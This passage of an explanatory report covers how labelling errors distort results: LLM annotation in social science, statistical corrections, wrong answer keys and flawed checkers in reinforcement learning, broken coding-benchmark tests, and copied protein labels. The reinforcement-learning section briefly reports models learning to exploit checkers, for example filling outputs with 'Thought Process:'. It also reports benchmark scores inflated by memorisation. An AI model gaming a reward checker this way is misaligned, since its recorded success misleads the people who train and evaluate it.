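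More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but accuracy was a poor guide for any single task. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time, and in another, labels with a score of 93% did so half the time. On several tasks, the models' errors did more harm than the same amount of random error, as one would expect if the errors were systematic and unevenly spread across the groups.

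The style of the prompt, such as whether it contained examples or detailed instructions, explained almost none of the variation in risk, but the exact choice of model and prompt could decide the result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Someone who tries several prompts and reports the one with the most interesting result can therefore find support for almost any claim, perhaps unintentionally. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a false finding was possible for 70% of the hypotheses with no difference.

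Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which made the tasks easier than real ones and so would lower the measured error rate. They also treated the human labels as free of error, which could raise it, because some of the conclusions they counted as wrong may have been right.

### Tests on newer models

All 18 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the 31% figure should not be applied to the much stronger models that have appeared since. Tests on newer models are smaller and measure somewhat different things, but they show that the choice of model still affects results.

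In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) used models including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 to label three political datasets. They kept each regression fixed and changed only the source of the labels. One regression compared how many uncivil tweets Republican and Democratic members of the US Congress post. Across the three datasets, changing the labeller could flip the sign of a coefficient, reversing the direction of the estimated relationship.

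They also found that the models tend to fail on the same texts. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tweets both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.52, while unrelated errors would have given about 0.13. The five best language-model setups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, a tenth of the dataset, so a majority vote among the five would correct none of these errors. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that the researchers had trained on human labels, got 182 of the 298 right, but the five would have outvoted it.

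In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 reasonable designs. These varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it judged offensive language and hate speech together, and whether it had to state its confidence. The measured share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Averaged over the designs, it was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

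Repeating a run with the same model and design gave almost the same labels, which could easily reassure a researcher who tested nothing else. The ordinary 95% interval for the share of hate speech was plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, but it grew to plus or minus 17.7 when Reiter and colleagues included the variation between models and designs. Human labels also shift when the instructions change, but less. Shares computed from the models' labels varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much across designs as shares computed from human labels, although the two sets of designs were not identical.

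Hate speech is an unusually contested category, so the range would probably be narrower for something like the topic of a parliamentary bill. But even strong 2026 models are far from perfect at assigning many of the labels that social scientists use. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested models including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without giving them any examples. The best F1 score by any model, averaged across categories, was 92.5% for types of figurative language, 83.9% for misinformation and 61.9% for emotions. Some of the shortfall may come from faulty or debatable reference labels.

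### Correcting a total with a checked sample

If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the earlier formula for the true share:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

With the right rates this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10, or 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The result is sensitive to the false positive rate. If the company believed that rate was 4%, it would get 11.0%, and if it believed 6%, it would get 8.9%.

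Estimating a low false positive rate takes many checked negatives, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, it missed 9 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. The researchers used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same across all of those pairs. Three errors in 94 pairs are also compatible with a true false positive rate from about 1% to 9%. Such a correction is useless if a model marks nothing as positive, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026).

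A more direct method is to have people label a random sample of the company's own messages and measure how far the model's average is off:

corrected share = average model label over all messages + average of (true label − model label) over the checked messages

Here a complaint counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose people check 500 randomly chosen messages and find 5 complaints the model missed (+1 each) and 22 false positives (−1 each). The average difference between their labels and the model's is −17/500, or −3.4 percentage points, so the corrected share is 13.5 − 3.4 = 10.1%.

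Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, which gives an interval from about 8% to 12%. That is much wider than 13.3% to 13.7%, but it contains the true value. Nearly all of the error comes from the small checked sample. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.3 points. Reducing that to 1.0 without the model would take about 830 human labels, so the model's 100,000 labels reduce the standard error about as much as 330 more human labels would.

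*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two families of methods built on this idea. Prediction-powered inference uses the checked sample to correct averages, regression coefficients and other statistics. Design-based supervised learning instead builds a corrected value for each item:

corrected value = model label + (true label − model label) / probability of being checked

The second term is zero for items that nobody checked. In the example, each message had a 0.005 probability of being checked (500/100,000), so each error in the sample represents 200 errors in the full set. A missed complaint gets the value 200 and a false positive gets −199. These values make no sense as labels for individual messages, but the average over all 100,000 messages is again 10.1%, and a researcher can use the values as the outcome in a regression.

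Comparing the countries requires a separate correction for each. The model's labels inflate the figure by 3.5 points in the first country and 8 points in the second. If the company took one checked sample from both and subtracted the average error of 5.75 points from each figure, it would get 7.75% and 12.25%. The overall average would be right, but the false gap of 4.5 points would remain.

Both methods require the company to choose the checked items at random, with a known and non-zero probability for every item, so it can't just check the messages that came in this morning. The same model and prompt must have labelled the checked items and the rest, because a new version of the model may make different errors. The correction also moves the result toward the human labels, including any mistakes in them. People should therefore label the sample without seeing the model's answer, which could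 sway them.

A random sample may contain too few of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studies job postings in which 13% belong to the category of interest and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 missed postings. In that application, the missed postings caused all of the bias, so the precision of the whole correction depended on those few records.

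Simple correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the model. If only 1% of the messages were complaints, with the same error rates and 500 checks, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.4 for the human labels alone, because the false positives add more noise than the model's labels remove. More refined versions avoid much of this loss by giving the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

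### Whether the correction is worth making

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) makes the econometric case for checked samples. It treats the model as a black box and argues that, to use its labels as they are, a researcher would have to know that they match the researcher's own measurement on every text. High accuracy isn't enough, because the bias depends on which texts the model mislabels.

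They show that when the label is the outcome in a regression, the bias equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same explanatory variables. In the complaint example, the explanatory variable is the country. The average error is 8 points in one country and 3.5 in the other, so the bias in the difference is 4.5 points. An error that is equally common everywhere shifts the overall level but doesn't change the comparison. To correct the bias, a researcher can run the same regression of errors on the checked sample and subtract the resulting coefficient from the original estimate.

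They tested this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, treated the human labels as known for only 250 of them, and estimated how topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Estimates from uncorrected model labels were substantially biased in most cases. The corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. On average, they were also closer to the right answer than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

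Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results from correction. They gave each method between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Mixing the human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false findings in 30% to 38% of the cases with no real difference. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably. A related method called confidence-driven inference, which chooses what to check partly by the model's reported confidence, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected methods missed far more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

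The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ludwig and colleagues measured how close an estimate came to the truth, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it was statistically significant. A confidence interval that accounts for labeling errors is wider, so small effects are less likely to be significant. Suppose complaints really are 3 points more common in one country, and the company checks 250 messages from each. At the first country's error rates, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points and would be significant only about three times in ten. With uncorrected labels, the difference would be significant almost every time, but so would the false gap of 4.5 points, which means that much of the statistical power researchers appear to lose by correcting their labels was illusory.

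Dataset size also matters. Ludwig and colleagues checked 5% of their bills. Baumann and colleagues included tasks in which human labels covered up to 70% of the texts, which leaves little for the model to add. A researcher with 2,000 texts may do best to label half of them by hand and skip the model. Someone with 100,000 messages and money for 500 checks will usually gain from combining hand labels with the model's, unless the category is rare or the model is poor.

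Correcting for errors can also show that the data are insufficient to answer the question. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two test conditions could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points once the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the error rates.

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, questions whether human labels should be the standard. Annotators get tired and apply rules inconsistently, and crowd workers may use language models to do the labelling. Hansen proposes instead that a model write new passages from the label alone, and that the label be accepted if these passages resemble the original. Two preliminary tests check that the model, when labelling its own passages, assigns the label it was given to write them, and that different labels produce clearly different passages. Hansen acknowledges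 that labelling errors and writing errors could cancel out and go undetected, but thinks this unlikely. The test can reject a bad label, but it does not provide the error rates a company needs to correct a percentage computed from the labels.

Other researchers avoid human labels by combining several imperfect ones. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses at least three. Such methods typically have to assume something about how the labellers' errors are related, and the overlap that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured makes it risky to assume independence. Ludwig and colleagues raise the same concern about labels from different models and from different prompts to one model. They think a researcher who believes a right answer exists should pay for a small checked sample.

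When people disagree about the right answer, a checked sample can only align the model with one group's judgement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 64 prompts per model and found that labels generally varied more from prompt to prompt on texts that human annotators disagreed about. A company needs to define what counts as a complaint before it measures the error rate of a model or a person.

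### Whether confidence reveals the errors

To reduce the amount of checking, many developers have the model rate its confidence in each label and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This works if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels rated at 90% confidence are right. A common measure of calibration, for which zero is a perfect score, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of labels with similar confidence, weighted by the number of labels in each band.

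Ibrahim and Zaki calculated this score, where lower is better, for 19 language models and for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. The best language model had a median score of 0.066. Jev had 0.157, which was better than 16 of the 19. On a typical task, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to about 38% of the items, and 82% of those labels were right. These confidence values are useful for sorting items, but they overstate how often the labels are right.

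The averages hide a complete failure on one task, rating empathy in peer-support conversations. When Jev was at least 90% confident, it was right 38% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the most common answer. A company that had people check only the low-confidence items would have accepted these labels unchecked. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) likewise reports one run in which the model's confidence identified the problem items and another in which the model was too overconfident for this to work.

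A model can apply the wrong definition consistently. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label toxic language, sometimes with a definition meant for a different task, such as a narrow definition of hate speech when the task was general toxicity. The models changed their labels to fit the wrong definition, but their confidence stayed about as high as it had been with the right one. Better prompts corrected only 35% of the models' initial mistakes, and the confident mistakes were the hardest to correct.

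Reiter and colleagues similarly found that a model's stated confidence predicted fairly well whether the model would repeat its label, but less well whether people would agree with it. Asking the model for its confidence also changed the labels, raising the measured share of offensive tweets by 2.3 points.

Confidence is therefore a reasonable way to decide which items to check more often, but not which items to leave unchecked. If the company checks a random 5% of its doubtful messages and a random 0.2% of its confident ones, it can correct for the unequal sampling rates and still get an unbiased total. If it never checks the confident ones, it cannot measure the errors among them. Storing the model's probabilities can also help later, as *Beyond Hard Labels* reports that a corrected regression can be more precise when researchers keep the probability for every possible label instead of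 only the most likely label.

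## Answer keys, tests and reward rules used to train models

Developers also use stored answers to train models, and an error in those answers can change how the trained model behaves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a question, a program checks the attempt, and training adjusts the model based on the result. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the stored answer, or key. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against stored tests. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the method is easy to use on a large scale.

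People write some of these answer keys and tests, models write others, and both make mistakes. The training program that uses the keys treats a wrong one exactly like a right one.

### How a stored answer changes a model

In a widely used version of RLVR called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, say 16. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The software then calculates, for each answer,

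advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

A reward can be wrong because the key is wrong or because the comparison is faulty. If the key is 0.5 and the model writes 1/2, a program that compares characters will reject the right answer. A programmer can fix that fault for all questions at once, but someone has to find wrong keys one by one. Zhu and Kang (2026) therefore regard wrong keys as the more persistent problem in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

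Even so, faulty comparisons are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. In another, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Tests for code often accept wrong programs because they try only some of the cases a program must handle.

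### When errors weaken the signal and when they reverse it

Suppose a share *p* of the model's answers is right. A false negative here is a right answer that earns no reward, and a false positive is a wrong answer that earns one. The expected recorded reward then follows the formula for the measured share of complaints, which rearranges to

false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate) × *p*

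GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the false positive rate at the front and leaves the multiplier in brackets. Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's index, or *J*.

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, *J* is 0.7. If a model improves from 30% to 40% right answers, its recorded reward rises from 41% to 48%. The reward rises by less than the model's accuracy, but it still favors right answers. If the two error rates add up to 100%, *J* is zero and right answers get no more reward than wrong ones. Above 100%, wrong answers get more reward, and training makes the model worse.

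In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that solved 12.8% of a set of Python problems before training. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random during training and ran each setting five times. The trained model solved 20.8% of the problems with no flips, 18.6% with *J* at 0.7, and 13.4% with *J* at zero. It solved 0.16% with a false positive rate of 60% and a false negative rate of 50%, which makes *J* −0.1.

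The group's theory predicts that whenever *J* is positive, random errors slow training but don't change the final accuracy. At a *J* of 0.5, the model would need about twice as many steps. The exception is training that penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, where the final accuracy does depend on *J*. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, too early to confirm that the noisy runs would have caught up. The kind of error also mattered. At a *J* of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

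### One question, sixteen answers

A wrong key makes a deterministic checker repeat the same error whenever the question comes up, while random flips fall on different answers each time. Suppose a question asks how many posts a straight 60-metre fence has if there is one every 5 metres, including one at each end. The right answer is 13, but whoever wrote the key divided 60 by 5 and stored 12. Of the model's 16 answers, eight are 13, four are 12 and four are other wrong numbers.

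With the right key, eight answers earn a reward, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. With the wrong key, only the four answers of "12" earn a reward. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each of those four gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. The last column shows rough average results if the key is right but the software flips a random quarter of the rewards.

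| Answer | Times given | Advantage, right key | Advantage, wrong key | Advantage, right key with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 8 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.50 |
| 12 | 4 | −1.00 | +1.73 | −0.50 |
| Other wrong numbers | 4 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.50 |

The random flips give a *J* of 0.5, which halves the signal but still favours the right answer. The wrong key rewards 12 and penalises the correct answer, 13, as heavily as a wild guess. On this question the false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 50%, so *J* is −0.5. If training continues until the model always answers 12, its recorded success rate on the question will be 100% even though every answer is wrong.

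An average over the whole dataset can hide this. If one question in ten had a key like this one and the checker scored the rest perfectly, the overall rates would be 10% and 5%, assuming the model answered half of each group of questions correctly. *J* would be a high 0.85, even though the signal was reversed on those questions. The other nine tenths may still teach the model to count fence posts properly, so the damage depends on how much of what the model learns on one question carries over to another.

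The damage also depends on whether the model ever gives the wrong answer stored in the key. If the key were 847, none of the 16 answers would match, all the advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* starts its analysis from this condition. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the training program used the model's own most common answer as the key. At first only 37% of those keys were right, yet 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong key. The most harmful keys are therefore those that contain the trained model's own typical mistakes, a particular risk when a similar model wrote the keys.

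### The case that wrong rewards do little harm

In 2025 two groups reported that models could learn well from very bad rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model for mathematics. They took the model's most common answer to each training question, kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, and used those wrong answers as the answer key. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with the correct answers. Even rewards assigned at random, as if by coin toss, raised it by 21.4 points.

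The same bad rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse, and Shao and colleagues did not conclude that answer keys are unnecessary. They suggested that training had brought out useful behaviors the Qwen model already had, such as writing Python code as it reasoned. The model wrote code more often under every bad reward. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they drop the wrong-key result and warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability.

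In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward for every answer the model gave. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72%, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed.

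They then ignored the keys and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model reached 70% before its answers grew so long that the software cut them off. This supports Lv and colleagues' view that most of the gain came from reasoning skills the model had acquired before this training. It also makes the test weak evidence of how well a model can learn from bad keys, since this one needed so little from them. Tolerance of bad keys also varied by model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed it down.

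### Zhu and Kang's re-examination

Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 answer keys from the dataset Shao and colleagues had used, which was meant to contain only wrong answers. Eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original dataset stored only one, so the others were counted as wrong. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

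To remove supposedly wrong keys that were actually correct, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question. A rule-based checker compared the keys with these lists, and GPT-5 then judged whether any of the remaining keys matched a listed answer written in a different format. This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 questions.

This method uses models to check a model's work, but its design limits the risk. If GPT-5 Pro wrongly lists an answer as valid, the only effect is a smaller dataset. To test the judge, the researchers checked 100 random decisions by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample. The last sample of 100 contained no errors. A judge that was wrong 3% of the time would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time (0.97^100 = 4.8%), so they put the upper limit on its error rate at 3%.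 If any correct keys remained in the dataset, the true harm of wrong keys would probably be somewhat larger than they measured.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong keys. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with right keys on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It was no more accurate than when the software rewarded any answer in the required format, so the wrong keys had contributed nothing useful. These results contradict the published claim that a model can learn from wrong keys almost as well as from right ones.

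The word "destructive" in the paper's title is a little strong for this result, because the model trained on wrong keys still did slightly better than the untrained one on a single attempt. With several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, which suggests that it had narrowed its range of approaches. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less harm, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. Using random numbers as keys did the most damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting point. That would not follow from the fence-post arithmetic, because a model should rarely match a random number.

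A developer watching the training run could easily have missed the problem. The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with the right ones, because the wrong keys contained answers the model already tended to give.

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified training methods with half of the answer keys wrong. None reliably beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. One method adjusts rewards for known error rates, and it failed even though the researchers supplied the true rates. It assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, so its correction can be wrong for questions where errors are more or less common than average.

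### Wrong keys that people wrote

All of those mathematics errors were artificial. For a realistic test, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each item pairs a question with a stored query. The checker runs the stored query and the model's query on the same database and rewards the model if the results match.

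A query stored as the answer key can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. Suppose the question is how many customers bought a desk in March, but the stored query counts orders. If one customer ordered twice, a model that counts orders gets the reward, and a model that correctly counts customers doesn't.

The researchers took 600 random items from BIRD's training data. One proposed corrections, a second independently checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), once on the original items and once on the corrected ones. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate when trained on the original items.

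Measuring that difference required a test set with reliable references. An outside group had corrected 161 of the 498 items in the standard set, so Zhu and Kang checked the corrections and used the corrected version.

This is the most relevant evidence for ordinary training data, since the errors were real and the models were much larger than those in the other experiments. But few datasets have so many errors, and each model went through the same 600 items ten times. A larger dataset with 5% of its keys wrong would presumably do less harm. BIRD's errors came from people, so replacing model-written keys with human-written ones doesn't guarantee quality.

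### How far the results conflict

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement disappears once researchers distinguish kinds of error. Lv and colleagues, like Rad and colleagues, studied random flips, which mostly slow learning. Zhu and Kang studied fixed wrong keys that followed the model's own mistakes, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of these keys grew. Stored keys produce fixed errors, so the results for random flips are a poor guide to their effects.

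Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model's results. In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the model, which they say can strengthen existing habits even when the rewards contain no information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that such training activates memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The gains from bad rewards largely vanished on newer problems from the 2025 AIME, which favours the memorisation explanation.

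The review also identifies an error that can do far more harm than a wrong key, which affects only one question. A checker may wrongly accept any answer with some simple feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature on every question. In one experiment, researchers made a checker reward answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened like a chain of reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

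Some false positives do not have this effect. In a study of programming tasks with weak tests, the recorded reward rose by 8.4 points because the tests accepted wrong programs, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed. The evidence for all these distinctions is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Little is known about how much wrong answer keys would harm today's strongest models.

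### Tests that rejected correct code

A coding model's measured performance also depends on stored tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, contains 500 tasks from real open-source software. The model receives a description of a problem and must change the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests, mostly written by the developers who made the original fix. Three software engineers had reviewed each task to remove unfair ones.

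OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description did not mention.

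In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The original developer wrote a function named get_annotation for this, and the tests import it by name. That name isn't in the task description, so a model could solve the problem correctly but fail the tests because it chose a different name.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which o3 had struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks are still 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

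Contamination of the training data made the problem of faulty tests worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. On such a task, a model that has seen the original fix can outscore a model that programs better but has not seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

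An audit of failed tasks cannot reveal wrong code that passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so it accepted 25 solutions that left out the conversion. Some of the new rejections may be mistakes, since tests written by models also have errors. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of such tests were defective.

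OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them, and a panel of engineers confirmed faults in 249. The two groups differed most over tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault.

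No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the software's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It switched to DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems with descriptions and tests that people wrote specifically for the benchmark, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. This avoids tests designed around one developer's fix, but tests written by people could still contain errors, as BIRD's human-written queries did.

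## Linked databases and knowledge graphs

In many databases, errors spread to other entries because software builds new entries from old ones, whereas a wrong answer key affects only one question.

Suppose the furniture company keeps a database of suppliers and products. A clerk adds a new desk, and the software fills in the import tax code by copying it from the most similar desk on file. If that code was wrong, both entries are now wrong. The software may also merge two records for "Larsen Ltd" as the same supplier, so that everything stored about either one applies to both. A query can also combine facts. The company buys from Larsen, Larsen belongs to a holding company, and a person under sanctions owns the holding company. If any of these facts is wrong, so is the conclusion that links the company to that person.

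A database designed for such queries is often a knowledge graph. Its nodes stand for things such as companies or diseases, and each edge is a statement that connects two nodes, such as (Larsen Ltd, owned by, Larsen Holding). Language models now build many of these graphs from text, but the effects of copying are best documented in protein databases, where errors from the 1990s were still causing problems twenty years later.

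### Protein labels copied from similar proteins

Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, much faster than they can find out in a laboratory what the protein does. UniProtKB is the most widely used database of protein functions. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025) cites estimates ranging from under 0.5% to 15% for the share of UniProtKB proteins linked to experimental data. For most of the others, software finds a protein with a similar sequence and copies its label.

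Copying a label from one protein to a similar one often works, because proteins with similar sequences usually share an ancestor and may share a function. But two related enzymes (proteins that speed up a chemical reaction) can carry out different reactions, which makes the copied label wrong. Some similarities also have nothing to do with ancestry. For example, segments that cross a cell's membrane look alike because they all have to repel water. Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber (2010), in *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, found such segments in more than a tenth of the 10,340 patterns that the Pfam database used to recognise parts of proteins, where they cause systematic false matches.

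Copying usually leaves no trace, but a misspelling once revealed it. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) reports 99 entries that described a protein as "Putaitve" instead of "putative". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if software had copied the description between related proteins. Six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so some of the repeats may instead have come from one team's software.

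Promponas and colleagues also traced a mistake that, unlike the misspelling, did harm. An entry from May 2010 described a fungal protein as a fusion of two parts, one of them an enzyme called aconitase. They found no evidence that the aconitase part existed. By April 2014, four entries for similar proteins in other fungi were labelled "aconitase", although none of those proteins resembled an aconitase.

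A copied label can also lose a qualifier. Pfam used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for domains, which are parts that many different enzymes share. Other databases copied the name without the word "domain", so it seemed to name a single enzyme that carries out both reactions, though no such enzyme exists in that group.

### How many labels were wrong

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured mislabeling in 37 families of enzymes that laboratories had already studied in detail. The families belonged to six superfamilies, which are larger groups of related enzymes that carry out different reactions. The researchers took 7,255 sequences from four databases, all labeled as members of these families, and put each sequence through four tests. It had to match the superfamily's known patterns, match the family's patterns, contain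 the amino acids needed for the reaction, and score above a threshold set for that family. If it failed any test, they counted the label as wrong.

The average error rate ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily, in the three databases that relied mainly on software. It was close to zero for most families in Swiss-Prot, where specialists review each entry. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of manual review, because Swiss-Prot contains a disproportionate number of well-studied proteins.

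About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR, one of the three software-labelled databases, were labels more specific than the evidence supported. In a typical case, the protein belonged to the superfamily but not to the family named in its label. In NR, 90% of the mandelate racemase labels were wrong. One mislabelled sequence looked like a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, and 11 very similar sequences had the same wrong label.

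Published experiments contradicted only six of the tests' 1,155 verdicts that a label was wrong, and when laboratories later studied 27 of the proteins, they confirmed 26 of the verdicts. There are still two reasons not to apply the error rates to all proteins. Superfamilies whose members carry out different reactions are unusually hard to label, and some of the wrong labels contained words such as "predicted" or "likely", which Schnoes and colleagues ignored because databases used them inconsistently.

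Almost none of the sequences submitted to NR in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Clusters of similar proteins with the same wrong label formed around early mistakes, which suggests copying. The records did not show where each label came from, so the researchers could not count the copies. Researchers can sometimes trace a single case with enough investigation, as *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* does for one misleading enzyme entry.

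Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated how many labels were wrong without using reference answers. The labels came from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, and were curated, meaning that specialists had assigned or approved them. The researchers measured how often similar proteins had the same labels, then added errors at known rates and recorded how fast the agreement fell. From that they worked backwards to the number of errors already present.

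For labels that specialists had based on similarity to another protein, agreement was 0.305 before the researchers added any errors, and it fell by 0.0282 for every ten percentage points of error they added. They estimated that agreement would be 0.442 if there were no errors at all. The existing error rate was therefore

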